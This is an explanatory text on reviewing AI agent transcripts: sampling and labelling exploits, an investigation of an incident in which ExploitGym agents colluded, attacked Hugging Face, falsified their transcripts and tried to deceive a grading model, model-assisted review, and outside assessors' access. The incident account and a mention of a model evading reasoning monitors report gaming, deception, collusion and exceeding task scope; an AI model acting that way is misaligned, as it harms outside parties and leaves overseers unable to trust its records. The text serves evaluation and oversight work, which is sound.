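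A random sample of 299 transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour present in 1% of runs, according to the rare-failure formula given earlier. The shop's 60 transcripts have only a 45% chance. The formula assumes that reviewers recognise the behaviour whenever they see it. If they miss one case in five, they need 373 transcripts for a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

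**Labelling.** The reviewers use categories that they wrote down beforehand, and a run can have more than one label:

| Label | What the reviewer sees | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | The repair removes the cause of the fault | Nothing |
| Exploited the check | The repair works only for the case the program checks | The pass becomes a failure |
| Wrongly failed | The check rejects a sound repair | The failure becomes a pass |
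| Blocked | A tool or the test computer broke | The shop repeats the run |
| Overstepped | The agent changed something outside its task | Nothing, but the shop investigates |

In a dangerous-capability test, a refusal would usually count as blocked too.

**Measuring agreement.** Two people separately label the same 50 transcripts. Each marks five as exploiting the check, but they agree on only three of those. They still agree on 46 of the 50 transcripts, or 92%, which sounds better than it is. If each had picked five transcripts at random, they would have agreed on about 82%, because most transcripts would have been unmarked by both. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

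kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The four disagreements are worth discussing one by one. In each, the agent may have read the check and then written a general repair anyway, and the reviewers had never decided whether that counts. If so, they should settle the question in writing and label the transcripts again.

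Of the 60 random runs, 51 passed, but the reviewers found that six of those exploited the check. They found no runs that were wrongly failed. If the same share of all 340 passes were exploits, the agent's true score would be about 75%, which is too low to pass the gate. The confidence interval for that share is about 5.5% to 23%, so the corrected score could be anywhere from 65% to 80%.

Changing those six runs to failures would not be enough, because the total number of exploited runs is probably about 40 and nobody has read most of them. The shop should repair the checks and repeat the whole test. Until then, the 75% estimate is a good reason for the manager not to act on the 85%.

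**Recording the result.** The record of a review needs only the decision before it, the decision after it, which tasks the shop repaired and when it will repeat the test. If reviews change no decisions in a year, the shop can read fewer transcripts. If they change half the decisions, its automatic scores aren't good enough to use alone.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Several findings described earlier depended on people examining more than the score. For example, OpenAI's engineers found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on which runs METR detected as cheating. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident went further, using transcripts to work out what the agents were trying to achieve.

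Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices in July and August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

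Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers, as the outcome alone might suggest. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30% to 40% of its targets. The agents had already worked out how to produce the proof without solving the task. But they believed that a model would read their transcripts, see how they had got the proof and disqualify them, so they looked for a way to deceive the model. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed with the proof they already had.

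The right fix depends on why the agents cheated. Removing the impossible tasks, or letting agents report one and stop, would have taken away much of their reason to cheat. Guarding the answers more closely would have done little, because many agents no longer needed them.

OpenAI had asked the investigators to consider whether the test contributed to the behaviour, and a developer has an interest in an explanation that puts some of the blame on a faulty test. That explanation is also incomplete, because impossible tasks can explain why the agents wanted to cheat but not why they were willing to attack an outside company. The transcripts show that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought the information would be useful to the group, and because they tended to help other agents. The investigators searched for agents that tried to warn a person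 and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. A developer can use findings like these, which it could not have learned from the agents' ExploitGym scores, to write new alignment tests.

The conclusion about motive is fairly well supported, because the agents' actions fit the reasoning they wrote down. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, just to give the others information about the scoring program. But the investigators couldn't test the explanation by changing what an agent believed and running it again, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from research use after the incident and the investigators had only its records.

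Those records also don't show how the model came to behave this way. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned remedies address the cause. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months. All three questions were outside the scope METR and OpenAI had agreed for the six days.

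### Who chose the transcripts?

The investigators' understanding of the incident changed as OpenAI gave them more records. They started with about 80 transcripts and soon received about 200 more, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they drew messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found that the transcripts contained only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity.

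For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it used a simple rule, selecting agents whose records mentioned where the messages were stored. Wijk and colleagues repeated their check on 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and six more to a likely author.

In the fuller set, they found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also learned that a word they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI meant the first selection to mislead, but an outside reviewer who reads only what a company selects can draw wrong conclusions from genuine records. A selection rule that reviewers can state and test, like the one for the third visit, makes such mistakes much less likely.

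Evaluators also have to consider how transcripts were selected when interpreting them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, but the investigators read only the transcripts of agents that had used the message board. About 700 of those 1,200 agents joined the attack, which doesn't show how the other agents would have behaved if they had found the board.

### Using models to read for people

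Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words. At one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years. Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided for free.

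The investigators ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening in them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then wrote reports on the highest-rated entries and some random ones. The investigators read a selection of the original passages. Tools such as Docent and Inspect Scout let other evaluators run similar searches on their own transcripts.

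The results depended heavily on how the search defined a behaviour. In one search, about 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches found around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other forms of tampering. Human reviewers would have the same difficulty without a written definition, but a model can apply an unsuitable definition to a thousand transcripts before anyone notices.

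The agents doing the analysis also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception found none of the falsified records. A later search for tampering found them in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed some that the investigators knew about. Greenblatt later wrote that the analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

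The investigators worry more about errors that make the agents' behaviour look better than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to protect the others, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

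They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they also thought the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the models, so the alternative to an imperfect reading was hardly any reading.

The investigators didn't measure an overall error rate, but Uchibeke's payment study provides one because his software could determine from the executed payments what had happened. One of the two models that judged the transcripts found 99.1% of the confirmed cases, and the other found only 64.4%. Both figures are for a simple question about payments. Questions about motive or deception would probably be harder to judge. When software can read the outcome directly from a database, as it could in that study, a model doesn't need to judge it.

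A company can estimate how much its own model misses by reading some of the transcripts that the model did not flag. Suppose a model reads 2,000 of the shop's transcripts and flags 40, and a clerk confirms that 30 of those contain a real problem. The clerk then reads a random 200 of the 1,960 unflagged transcripts and finds two more. This suggests that the model missed about 20 cases and caught about 60% of the real problems. The estimate is rough, because finding two cases in 200 is compatible with anywhere from 5 to 70 missed cases.

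A person should read the original transcript whenever a finding would change a decision or claims that an agent deceived someone or had a particular motive. Summaries are least reliable for claims about deception and motive. The person needs to read the surrounding record as well as the quoted passage, because a sentence such as "I'll replace the file" may describe sabotage or an ordinary repair. If the model reading the transcripts is the same as the one under review, or closely related to it, people should check more of its findings or use a different developer's model to read some of the transcripts.

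### What a transcript can't show

Even an expert who reads the whole transcript depends on it being accurate. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The cases investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more thorough falsification would have been harder to see. A developer can protect against this by keeping a separate log on a computer the agent can't reach and comparing it with the transcript.

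The reasoning in a transcript is harder to verify, because there is no second record of why a model did something. In this incident the agents rarely seem to have considered that anyone would read their reasoning. They openly described plans to falsify their actions, and a search for agents that manipulated their reasoning found none. This made the records unusually informative. In 2025, when reporting its work with Apollo Research on covert behaviour, OpenAI warned that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning people can't read. GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded monitors of its reasoning when testers pushed it to, so agents in later incidents may be less candid in their reasoning.

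Reviewers therefore learn more from comparing reasoning with actions than from reading either alone. If the shop's agent writes that it has checked an order and the log has no record of that step, the reviewer has found a false statement without knowing what the model actually thought. Some developers hide their models' full reasoning from customers, so the shop may have only the log.

The reviewer also has to understand the work. A clerk can recognise a bad refund but may not know whether an agent repairing a server needed the access it asked for. The Hugging Face agents wrote to each other in dense abbreviations, and Wijk and colleagues found single messages and passages of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of context. They talked to nine OpenAI researchers to understand the agents' behaviour and how the company had compiled the records. A reviewer who can't get that kind of help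 should have a "don't know" label, or uncertain cases will end up under whichever label seems closest.

Hindsight is also a problem when people investigate a run they know went wrong. Suppose the shop's agent takes the website offline, and a reviewer finds that it had written "I'll skip the tests for now" an hour earlier. An alarm based on that sentence would mostly stop good work if the sentence also appears in 30 of every 100 harmless runs, even though it looks like a missed warning in hindsight. The reviewer should look for the sentence in a random sample of ordinary runs before recommending an alarm. It also helps to mix the transcripts of failed and successful runs, remove the endings, and ask a colleague to predict which runs failed.

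### Which outsiders may read the records?

Outside testers have usually had much less to read than the Hugging Face investigators did. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning, but get little other information. At the middle level, they see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about it, such as the developer's own test results. At the highest, they can examine and retrain the model, and they get comprehensive information about it.

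Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, partly because seeing the model's reasoning can help them distinguish a refusal from a real limit. They are also more likely to leak information. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work with several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. This is relevant to METR, which now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with ordinary precautions, such as temporary accounts and logs of what each evaluator opened.

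For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and needed the companies' approval to include non-public information in the public report.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic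 grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, for instance, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

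OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, which thezvi quotes at length:

| Assessor | What it examines | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, using training data, saved versions of models and monitoring records | Six people for four months, on models and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
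| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

METR can decide what to look for within its training run, and can examine the run's transcripts and OpenAI's monitoring records. That should let it find failures that the company's monitors missed. OpenAI has tentatively agreed to a broader study of the monitors.

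Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026). Apollo can't publish what those employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers will therefore know that evidence is missing, but without it they may not be able to judge how Apollo reached its conclusion.

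In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's. thezvi points out that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, that their time is short, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI's power to approve the members of many of the assessors' teams. Its publisher is suing OpenAI, but the terms the assessors have published support much of the criticism.

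An outside team may also soften its report without being told to. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the credits, and say their report mentions anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. But they acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by knowing that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting investigators after the next incident, though they stand by their conclusions. This pressure would be weaker if developers had to admit investigators after a serious incident, because developers could not then refuse them access over a critical report.

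None of the reported terms lets an outside assessor stop a release or a training run. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but METR can only publish and, unlike a bank regulator, cannot order the company to change what it does. At OpenAI, the power to delay a model belongs to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, as saying that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models.

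Assessors' right to publish can influence a company's decision only if they finish before the company decides. The Hugging Face report appeared more than six weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it signed the four agreements, and Apollo's assessment will run into March 2027. Transluce hopes to study early next year how OpenAI uses test results in its release decisions, which would at least show whether OpenAI reads such reports before a release. For an assessor's findings to affect a particular model, OpenAI would have to wait for the report and answer it before deciding, but the reported terms require neither.
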